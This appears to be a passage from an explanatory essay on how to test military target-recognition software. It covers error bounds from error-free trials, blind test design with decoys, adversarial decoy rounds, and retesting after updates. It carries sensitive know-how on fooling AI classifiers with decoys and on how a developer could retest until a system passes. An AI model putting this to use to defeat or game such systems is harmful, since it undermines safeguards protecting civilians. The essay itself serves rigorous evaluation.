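| Trials, all without error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The approximation is slightly too high when there are few trials, giving 30% instead of 26% for ten trials. To support a claim that the error rate is below 1%, testers need about 300 trials with no errors, 473 with one error or 628 with two.

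Testers should set the number of trials and the pass mark in advance. Otherwise a developer could keep adjusting a failed system and testing it again until it passed. A system with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without an error. If a developer tries 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 63%.

The result also applies only to the kind of error tested. A system that has rejected 300 decoys might still mistake buses for tanks or overlook real tanks. For buses, even a 1% error rate may be too high, since a system that examines 10,000 civilian vehicles a day could label 100 of them military. Showing that the error rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without an error.

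When real targets are rare, far fewer than 99% of "real target" verdicts can be correct even if the error rate is below 1%. If only one object in 100 is real, a system that accepts 1% of decoys and finds 90% of real tanks is correct in 48% of its "real target" verdicts.

#### What counts as a trial

Three hundred frames of one inflatable tank are closer to one trial than to 300. Suppose testers film ten decoy designs 30 times each and the system makes no mistakes. They have 300 correct results but have tested only ten designs. Even if those ten were a random sample of all designs, up to 26% of designs could still fool the system.

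Testing under different conditions also divides the evidence. Three distances and four kinds of weather make 12 combinations, so 300 trials divided evenly would give 25 for each. With no errors in those 25, the upper bound on the error rate for that combination is about 11%. Supporting a claim of "below 1%" for each combination separately would take about 3,600 trials in total. Testers could use fewer if they had good reason to think that some conditions don't affect the error rate, but fog and long range probably do.

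### A credible test of a decoy or intent claim

To test a claim that software can recognise decoys, independent testers would use decoys that the developer had never seen, including cheap inflatables, heated copies and wrecks. They would also use civilian vehicles and working tanks with cold engines, netting or damage. Real vehicles and decoys should take turns in the same positions, so that the software can't score well by recognising the location.

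The organisers would place the objects themselves, so they would know which were real. They would withhold this information from the developer and operators until the system had recorded its classifications. The published results would give false targets and missed targets separately for each range, weather condition and decoy type, because a single average could hide a decoy design that fools the system every time.

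An opposing team would then try to defeat the system. After each round, the team would learn which decoys had passed and could modify the others. Allowing these changes matters because, in the umbrella experiments, a redesigned pattern got past a defence that had usually caught the original.

The 3/n rule doesn't apply to this part of the test, because the team is searching for cases in which the system fails. The useful results are the best decoy the team found, what that decoy cost and how much the team knew about the software. If a small team can find, in two weeks, a design that passes as a real target half the time, the buyer should assume that an enemy can find one too. If the team finds none, a better-funded enemy might still succeed.

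The system should also be able to return "unknown". Testers would have to report how often it did so for real targets, decoys and civilian objects, because a system that always returns "unknown" never mislabels anything. If an "unknown" result leaves doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the treaty requires the attacker to presume that they are. When the only doubt is whether a tank is real or plywood, the commander can weigh the cost of the weapon against the chance of destroying a real tank.

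Testers can't reproduce real intentions the way they can set out tanks and decoys, so they would have to test a narrower prediction, such as whether a driver will stop at a barrier. The drivers should include lost, hurried and frightened people as well as volunteers who try to look harmless until the last moment.

Testers should retest the software after every update, because a change that fixes one weakness can create another. In the Dutch camouflage study, one retrained version did better on multi-spectral camouflage but worse on camouflaged vehicles overall. Testers can repeat the old trials to look for new errors, but they also need new decoys, since developers may have tuned the software to the old ones.

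Approval rules can make retesting less likely. A September 2026 Pentagon memo on counter-drone systems bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. That saves time when nothing important has changed. If a similar rule covered target recognition, officials would have to decide whether retraining counts as a material change, and they might not know until they had tested the new version.

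MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that the Pentagon also plans to use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which autonomous systems to keep. Combat can reveal failures that no tester thought of, but a count of targets destroyed would include any decoys mistaken for real targets.
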